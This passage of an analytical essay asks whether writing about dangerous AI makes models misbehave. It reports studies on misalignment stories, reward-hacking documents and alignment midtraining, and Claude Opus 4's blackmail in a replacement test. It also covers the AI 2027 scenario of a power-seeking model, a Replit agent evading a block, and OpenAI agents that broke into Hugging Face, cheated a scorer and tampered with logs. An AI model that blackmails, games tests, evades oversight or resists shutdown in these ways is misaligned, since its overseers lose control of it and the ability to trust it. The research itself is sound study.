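Another version gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained the finished ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them misalignment stories. It then chose the misaligned action about 74% of the time on the matching questions and 68% on the others. Both rates are well above chance, and this version used only about a tenth as many story tokens. Text seems to affect the model more when it comes late in pretraining.

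The main comparison also bears only on the counterfactual baseline, because the researchers trained the two models separately and the first model's 45% never turned into the second's 51%. The sentence *would have been* false without the added stories, but nothing shows that it *was* false when somebody wrote them.

### Ordinary text or no text about AI

Using the ordinary model as the baseline was a choice, because that model has also had some exposure to what the experiment tests. Its training data is ordinary web text, which contains many warnings and stories about AI.

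If the sentence is changed to "The model will choose misaligned actions at least 40% of the time" and applied only to the questions with matching stories, it is true of the ordinary model without any added stories. Someone who takes that model as the baseline will say the prediction was right from the start. But the filtered model chooses misaligned actions only 31% of the time, so someone who takes it as the baseline will say that people's writing about AI made the prediction true. They can agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether the prophecy fulfilled itself.

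The right baseline depends on which writing is suspected of making models misbehave. For a single essay, the baseline is a model trained on all the same text except that essay, and no experiment of this size could detect the difference. This is one reason AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, doubts that its own forecasts will do harm. Another is its view that post-training matters more in the most capable models. For everything people have written about dangerous machines, the filtered model is the closer comparison.

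The comparison is rough because the filter's keywords included "machine learning" and "neural networks", so it removed a lot of ordinary technical writing as well as text about killer robots. The 14-point gap between the two models measures the effect of all this text together, and nobody knows how much of it comes from predictions. Ignorance of what an AI is doesn't seem to explain why the filtered model does better, because ignorance should have pushed its score towards 50%, and the score moved away from 50%. Perhaps the model defaults to acting as a conscientious person would.

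### The same stories after post-training

The models in the table had not yet been post-trained, and almost nobody uses a model in that state. Tice and colleagues therefore gave every version the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on roughly 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

After post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 35% of the questions with matching stories, compared with 27% for the model trained on misalignment stories throughout. In Merton's terms, the stories were a self-fulfilling prophecy before post-training, when they made the model worse, and a suicidal prophecy afterwards, when the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one.

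Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. That would fit some other findings, but they didn't test it here. They also trained only one model of each kind, so another run might come out differently. This model's rate of misaligned choices had already dropped early in midtraining, although the share of misalignment stories had stayed the same, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

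The reversal also disappears when the stories come late in training. Models trained on them only in midtraining, or in the extra billion tokens after it, chose misaligned actions about 45% of the time after post-training, ten percentage points more than the ordinary model. No version reached 50% after post-training, so the claim "at least half the time" ended up false for all of them.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real predictions. The researchers wrote a test and then supplied thousands of documents about most of its questions, which is much more exposure than the internet provides. Choosing one of two listed actions is also very different from taking one. And language models wrote the stories on request, and nobody involved believed they described what the next model would do.

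### Larger models and harder tests

The most direct follow-up is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. Korbak and his co-authors took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the alignment stories, a second on the same number of misalignment stories, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, without any safety training.

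On the original two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on the two sets of stories usually behaved similarly, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained without stories. In tests where the model acted on its own, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the averages for the three copies did not differ significantly.

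Documents about misbehaving AI sometimes made a model behave better than no documents did. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but one possibility is that both kinds of story draw attention to the same issues, which helps the model learn good behaviour later. If so, the subject of a prediction could matter more than whether it is gloomy or cheerful. The company cautions that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few, and that the models may simply have become better at noticing tests.

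Later training can also undo the effect of the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 110 billion parameters the invented job of choosing which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship.

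When the researchers tested the largest model on cases where the charter conflicted with profit, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had likewise found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

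Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, however, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. Asking a model what it values might therefore be a poor way to find out whether a prophecy about it has come true.

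The researchers also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. The charter documents still raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the documents only described the rules without showing a dispatcher applying them. This matters for predictions because a statement like "The next model will resist shutdown" describes a behavior without showing how a model would carry it out.

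These results suggest that a model's eventual behavior is still fairly open when pretraining ends. Stories in the pretraining data can shift that behavior, but developers can reverse the shift with a few hundred examples they haven't chosen yet.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Anthropic blames text that portrays AI as evil for its Opus 4 model's use of blackmail in a test, and it published its evidence in 2026. According to Fortune (2025), the model learned that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

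In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, or training on other skills might have caused it. Or safety training might have consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and not covered situations where the model acts on its own. Without guidance, the model would have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way. They favour the third explanation and think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

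Part of the evidence is that post-training doesn't seem to have caused the problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter public version, describes a scaled-down run on a smaller model in which post-training reduced the misbehaviour slightly and then stopped helping. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which the company likewise says that post-training made the blackmail neither worse nor better.

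The rest of the evidence comes from adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. Kutasov and colleagues generated fiction about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, a document setting out the character Anthropic wants the model to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on them reduced misbehaviour in the tests. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

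This shows that text can reduce blackmail, but not that text caused it. Conversations in which the model advises people on ethical dilemmas also reduced the misbehaviour, and nobody thinks a shortage of those conversations was the "original source". In OpenAI's blackmail test, even stories about misbehaving AIs made the model behave better than it did with no stories. The direct test would be to pretrain a Claude model without the science fiction, which would be very expensive. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues is the closest thing to that test, and its lower score gives the explanation some support. Science fiction probably contributed, but nobody knows how much.

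### False reports about Claude

The stories so far have been about AI in general or invented systems. Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of training on false reports about an existing, named model. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the tests that check a program.

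Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance", and the other describes a world in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. The researchers then trained several base models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that offered an opportunity to reward hack. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack.

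In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In a base model from Claude's smaller Haiku line, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. But one large model didn't hack more after the first set, and the smallest model didn't hack less after the second. Another language model did the scoring, partly on vague criteria such as whether a description was pretentious.

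Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Tampering with tests, already rare, fell to about zero, and only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some of which may have been noise. But some effects of the documents could persist. In one experiment, post-training first reduced reasoning about reward to a very low level in every model. When the researchers then rewarded hacking directly, all the models hacked more, but those trained on the first set of documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

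Training on reassuring documents also has limits. A model that learns to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this with documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking favorably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations fairly predictably but do not easily override old ones. If a model already associates powerful AI with menace, optimistic predictions added late in training may not remove that association.

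Merton's false-belief condition fits the reports about Claude better than it fits any prediction about an untrained model. Claude already existed, and the claim "Claude will always reward hack when given the chance" was false of it. That claim didn't come true, since a model that hacks 9.1% of the time is far from always hacking. The claim that Claude never hacks was also false, and it remained false at rates of 3.5% or 2.9%. Although the two reports contradicted each other, each made its own claim slightly less inaccurate.

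### Is it still the same model?

Even if a retrained model had hacked at every opportunity, it might not have been the model the documents described. They were about "Claude, Anthropic's flagship model", a finished assistant, but Hu and colleagues trained base models that had never been that assistant. Meanwhile, the Claude that people were using kept the same weights and behaved as before.

If "Claude" names a particular set of weights, the reports were false of those weights and always will be. Training produced different weights, and what is true of those doesn't make the reports true. But people also use the name for a product that persists across versions, just as the Last National was still the same bank after its money was gone. In that sense, a report about Claude could start out false and become true.

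The second way of talking is easier to accept when training changes little. The version of Tice and colleagues' model that was trained on misalignment stories at the end began as the finished ordinary model and received only about 0.2% more training. Its rate of misaligned choices on the matching questions rose from 45% to about 74%. It seems natural to call this one model that changed. If so, the statement "The model chooses misaligned actions at least half the time" went from false to true in the way Merton described. For the version that was trained on the stories from the beginning, there was no earlier model whose behaviour could have changed.

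The mechanism may depend on whether the description matches the role that the prompt gives the model. One expert whom AI Futures Project consulted worries more about documents that name a specific model than about documents on AI in general, because a later model might identify as the one named. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the name made a difference, because they didn't include a version in which the same documents named some other model. But names do seem to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario with an opportunity to sabotage research, it misbehaved much more often if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

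The role could also be a broad category, such as superhuman AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a remark by Evan Hubinger, who took part in both Anthropic studies. He thinks the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because writing about those is so much darker. Text that nobody meant as a description of any actual model could then shape a model that fits the description.

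### The test sentence

"The next model will resist shutdown" is about a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can't be false in the way the reports about Claude were. The statement "The current model resists shutdown" could be false today and still make the next model resist, if it appeared often enough in the training text. The false report would then have helped to bring about resistance in the next model rather than the one it described, unless one counts the two as the same model.

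The test sentence, read as a prediction, may well have been false of the model the company would have trained on other text. Experiments can support a claim like that once someone has chosen a baseline and a threshold, but researchers must run them after post-training, because post-training can reverse the effect.

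## AI 2027's forecast of a power-seeking model: how much is settled before training

Post-training can undo what a model has picked up from stories, but in one well-known forecast post-training itself goes wrong. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes an invented company called OpenBrain. By September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human, and about 300,000 copies of it are running at roughly 50 times the speed of human thought. OpenBrain has written a specification of the goals and rules its models should follow. Agent-4 has instead come to value success at its tasks, and it treats the specification much as a chief executive might treat unwelcome regulations.

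### How Agent-4 goes wrong

Nobody at OpenBrain intends this. The company first trains an earlier model, Agent-3, to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. It then rewards the model for succeeding at long, difficult tasks. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training of the same kind. Information and resources help with almost any task, so the model learns to acquire them, at first to be a better assistant. But working through that reason every time takes computation, so training gradually removes that step, and the model ends up pursuing information and resources for their own sake. OpenBrain also rewards honesty, but outside the narrow range of claims it can check, it can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest.

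In the AI 2027 scenario, a single copy of Agent-4 doesn't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves, for much the same reasons as a company does.

Agent-4 is fictional, so the forecast has to be restated as a claim about real systems before it can be judged true or false. It could be a general claim that training very capable models mainly to succeed at long tasks tends to make them value success and influence above their developers' rules. It could also be a claim that one particular model, the first real system as capable as Agent-4, will have these priorities. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their account of the model's goals "best-guess speculation" and say that researchers have no consensus on the question.

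Pressures that almost any training plan puts on a model might have helped make either claim true or false in April 2025. Whatever those pressures didn't settle would depend on the particular plan, its data, and luck.

### Pressures that most plans share

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different AI systems would end up with some of the same drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. An agent with almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on, keeps the goal it has and gains resources. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

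If this argument works, the claim about the tendency could have been true long before anyone wrote *AI 2027*, and it would have stayed true even if nobody had written it.

Critics reply that the argument assumes a system that already has a goal and plans ahead to achieve it in all sorts of situations, and doesn't show that training produces such a system. A chess program would win more games if nobody could switch it off, but it only considers moves on the board. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also questioned how much the argument shows about agents that do have goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and worked out which actions would be rational for it. He found some bias towards keeping its options open and its desires unchanged, but none towards acquiring resources.

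The scenario partly avoids this criticism because training rewards the habit of acquiring resources, so Agent-4 doesn't have to work out that they are useful. Some evidence suggests that rewards have side effects of this general kind. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in simple grid games, where a visible reward stands in for what the designers want and a hidden score measures safety. Leading models that hadn't been trained on the games earned high rewards while doing worse on the hidden score. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward further but didn't improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. The paper concludes that the problem comes from optimising a stand-in and isn't specific to particular training choices.

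Gaming a score, however, is very different from seeking power. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the models mostly behaved better in conversational tests as their training on mathematics and coding went on, though not on the blackmail test. If success at hard tasks reliably made models seek influence, one would expect some sign of it in these tests. These models were far less capable than Agent-4 and their tasks were much shorter, so the result is evidence against that tendency but does not refute it.

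### The plan and the data

Two companies can put the same pressure on their models and get different results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models mathematical puzzles and let them edit both their answers and the program that checked the answers. Some models learned to cheat without any encouragement. Others learned to cheat only if their earlier training had included examples of cheating, and a few examples were enough. Once they had started cheating, models that could solve the puzzles stopped solving them.

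Data can also push a model towards good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The model then did better on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered. Until a developer decides whether to train a model this way, an important influence on its behaviour remains unsettled.

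Studies of *emergent misalignment* provide some of the best evidence of how much is settled once the training plan and an early version of the model exist. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity while it read a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well-behaved its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the pace of training, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and misbehaved less elsewhere. So once the model and the data were in place, part of the result could be predicted before the narrow training began.

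When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, no company had the weights of a 2027 model, and presumably none had settled on its training data or rewards. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were therefore predicting both the training plan and what it would produce.

### Ten runs of the same training

Even a complete training plan leaves something to chance. Developers normally start with random weights and train on the data in a random order, and a number called the *seed* determines both. Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

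*hacktrace* (2026) studies coding models that can learn to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The researchers trained a model ten times, changing only the random seed. Seven runs ended in cheating, two collapsed and produced nothing useful, and one stayed honest. The cheating runs passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time but the full set less than 2% of the time. When the researchers changed one training setting, seven runs stayed honest, two cheated and one collapsed.

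Before the first ten runs, someone could have predicted both that "training like this usually leads to cheating" and that "the run with seed 9 will cheat." The plan already settled whether the first prediction was true. If it was, it remains true even though the run with seed 9 turned out honest. It would also be a good reason to expect cheating in a run that nobody has started, though it wouldn't settle what that run will do. Similarly, *AI 2027*'s claim about a tendency could have been true in 2025, before it was settled how any one model would turn out.

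Ten runs don't measure a tendency very precisely. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The count also depends on where the researchers separated honest runs from cheating ones. With the second value of the setting, they called one run honest although it passed the visible tests 25 percentage points more often than the full set, and another cheating when the gap was 33 points.

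Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that choosing the seed in advance does not settle which model training will produce. They repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, seed and starting weights. The new models resembled the original, and each other, barely more than models trained from different seeds did. The two repeats differed only in tiny irregularities in how the chips carried out the calculations. No forecaster could have known those irregularities, even if the past had already fixed them, as a determinist can say.

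In their main experiment, Chang and his co-authors measured how much of the variation in models' safety came from planning and how much from luck. They took small models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds for each, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in failure rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the examples in post-training for 19%. These shares are rough, and the dataset's could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

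Luck mattered much more for *which* prompts got through. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only a little further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. It may therefore be easier to forecast that a future model will misbehave fairly often than what it will do in one situation, such as when someone tries to switch it off.

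Runs can also differ well before anyone notices. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 pretraining runs at the point where they were equally good at their pretraining task. After the same further training, their scores on new problems ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. The runs that scored best when further trained from this point were mostly the ones that scored best when further trained from the end of pretraining, with a correlation of 0.84. The ranking was therefore largely set by the earlier point, though it didn't show in the pretraining scores. The problems had no evident connection with alignment, but if the same is true of resisting shutdown, whether a model will resist could become nearly settled partway through pretraining without anyone being able to tell.

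It isn't clear how far any of this applies to the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 pretraining runs of fairly small models, found mostly consistent results and a few outliers. For larger models, there is less evidence on misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models on thirteen datasets and finds wide differences in how easily narrow training makes them misbehave. But the researchers trained each combination only once, so some of those differences may be due to chance. A company that trains its largest model once likewise can't tell whether the result is typical.

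### Turner and the AI Futures Project

Companies may also train models on *AI 2027* itself. A month before it appeared, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned of self-fulfilling misalignment on his website and in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He wanted companies to test for the effect and, if it was real, to change the training data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls the idea "pretty hypothetical".

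Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks post-training matters more, and gives Claude as an example. Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about the subject. The group expects the influence of post-training to grow as companies devote more of their computing power to hard problems, and thinks this work will make models value success and power. It cites a coding agent at Replit as an early sign. The agent edited a file it had been told not to edit. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block and then tried to talk users into making the change.

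The group also calls its scenario a drop in the ocean and says companies could filter out such texts if they proved harmful. But it allows that if the scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, a future model might recognise itself more readily in Agent-4 than in the Terminator.

Turner agrees with the AI Futures Project that self-censorship wouldn't make a noticeable difference among trillions of other words. He said so in a note he added after Kokotajlo asked him to make clear that people should go on discussing the risks. So he and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about the combined effect of all writing on dangerous AI.

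Suppose a model like Agent-4 appears in 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right about post-training, it would have appeared even if nobody had ever written about misbehaving machines. The claim that such models tend to seek power would have been true all along, and the scenario would have been a correct prediction that didn't cause the tendency. If Turner's worry is justified, the tendency exists partly because the training data is full of such writing. But most of that writing predates April 2025, when Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features a murderous computer, came out in 1968. The claim would then have been true when it was published, and earlier authors would have helped to make it true, so the genre as a whole could be self-fulfilling even if no single work in it was.

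Filtering every text about dangerous AI out of the training data is one way to test which of them is right. The tendency should weaken if those texts produce it and survive if post-training does. Tice and colleagues' filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one, but it was small and had none of the long training on difficult tasks that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

Knowing what to filter is also hard. Turner's essay cites a method for estimating which training texts most influenced a model's answer. For an answer about wanting to stay switched on, the method identified a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. Bronson Schoen, commenting on the essay, noted that the next text on the list was about an exhausted man watching a snake that might bite him. A model could learn about self-preservation from many stories about people who don't want to die. Another commenter,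 Raemon, expected a superhuman system to rediscover strategies like self-preservation even if its training data left them out, which is the instrumental convergence argument again.

### Warnings meant to fail

The scenario could also change what developers do. In an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo wrote that the group was highly uncertain but hoped the story would help people prepare. He would presumably be pleased if a company read it, rewarded honesty more carefully and got a well-behaved model.

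The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended warnings of this kind in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought that where technology might cause a catastrophe, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. People who prophesy doom do so to prevent it, and Jonas considered it very unfair to mock them when the disaster doesn't happen, since their warnings may have prevented it.

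But it is not clear that the warning was false. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy discussed a deeper difficulty, which is that people often know a disaster is likely and still don't believe in it. As long as it is only one of several possible futures, they can hope for another. And if they do prevent it, it can seem that there was nothing to fear.

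Dupuy treats the future as fixed, but fixed partly by how people react when they hear about it. He wants a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still comes true after people react to it. "There will be a disaster" isn't one if everyone who hears it prevents the disaster, so he keeps a small chance that the disaster happens anyway, by accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because a war could still start by mistake.

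This may be good psychology, but it changes the forecast. Saying that a disaster will happen unless people stay vigilant, and might happen even then, is different from saying that it will happen. The conditional reading gives the same result more directly. The warning "If you go on training like this, you will get a model like Agent-4" stays true when the company heeds it and stops, whereas on the particular reading a successful warning turns out wrong. Dupuy would probably object that conditional warnings don't frighten people enough to act. That may be so, but it concerns how well the warnings work rather than whether they are true.

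The conditional reading makes a failed forecast easy to excuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. Merton's prophet can similarly point to the disaster as proof that he was right. Testing the claim of prevention would require carrying out the abandoned plan, preferably with a small model that couldn't do much harm.

A warning can also push developers towards the outcome it describes. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. An executive who learned from this mainly that rivals are close might speed up development and cut back the work on honesty that OpenBrain neglected. Like Velleman's woman wondering whether to visit her sister, developers can't settle the forecast just by looking for more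 evidence, because it is partly about their own decisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in looked rather like part of the AI 2027 scenario. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on it that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

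noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

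The agents put success at a task above the rules and acted as a group, as Agent-4's copies do in *AI 2027*. Although this resemblance makes it natural to conclude that the forecast was right, the incident surprised one of the investigators, who calls it a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The break-in is good evidence that models *can* behave like this in 2026. It says much less about whether the forecast was already true in April 2025, because several different histories could have led to it:

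- Training models to succeed at hard tasks may generally have this effect. The claim about the tendency was then true in 2025, and the break-in is an instance of it.
- OpenAI may have happened to reward this behaviour in a few training runs. A company with other rewards would have seen nothing like it, and in 2025 the outcome was still open.
- It may have been an unlucky run. The 1,200 agents don't count as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence, since they were copies of one model or a few and were reading each other's messages.
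- The models may have learned from their training text that AI agents conspire against their overseers. Earlier writing would then have helped to bring about what it described.

An observer would have seen the same messages and the same attack in each case. METR has asked for investigations that could distinguish some of these histories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Even then, investigators would probably have to retrain a model with different rewards, a different seed or filtered text to learn which of these factors caused the misbehaviour.

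The agents also weren't seeking power in any obvious sense. They were trying to get a better score, and nothing in the published account of their motive suggests that they were trying to avoid being switched off. Anyone who counts the break-in as a success for *AI 2027* has to specify which of the forecast's claims the break-in confirms.

### The test sentence

The copies of Agent-4 could resist shutdown as a group even if no individual copy would, so anyone who predicts that "the next model will resist shutdown" first has to say whether they mean each copy or the group.

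The sentence was already true or false in April 2025 if it is a claim about what this kind of training tends to produce, and researchers can gather evidence about that by training many small models. If it is a claim about one model of 2027, it was probably not yet settled, because its truth depended on a plan that nobody had made and on a training run that could have gone differently even with the same plan and seed. If that model does resist, its developers will still have to find out whether this kind of training usually leads to resistance.
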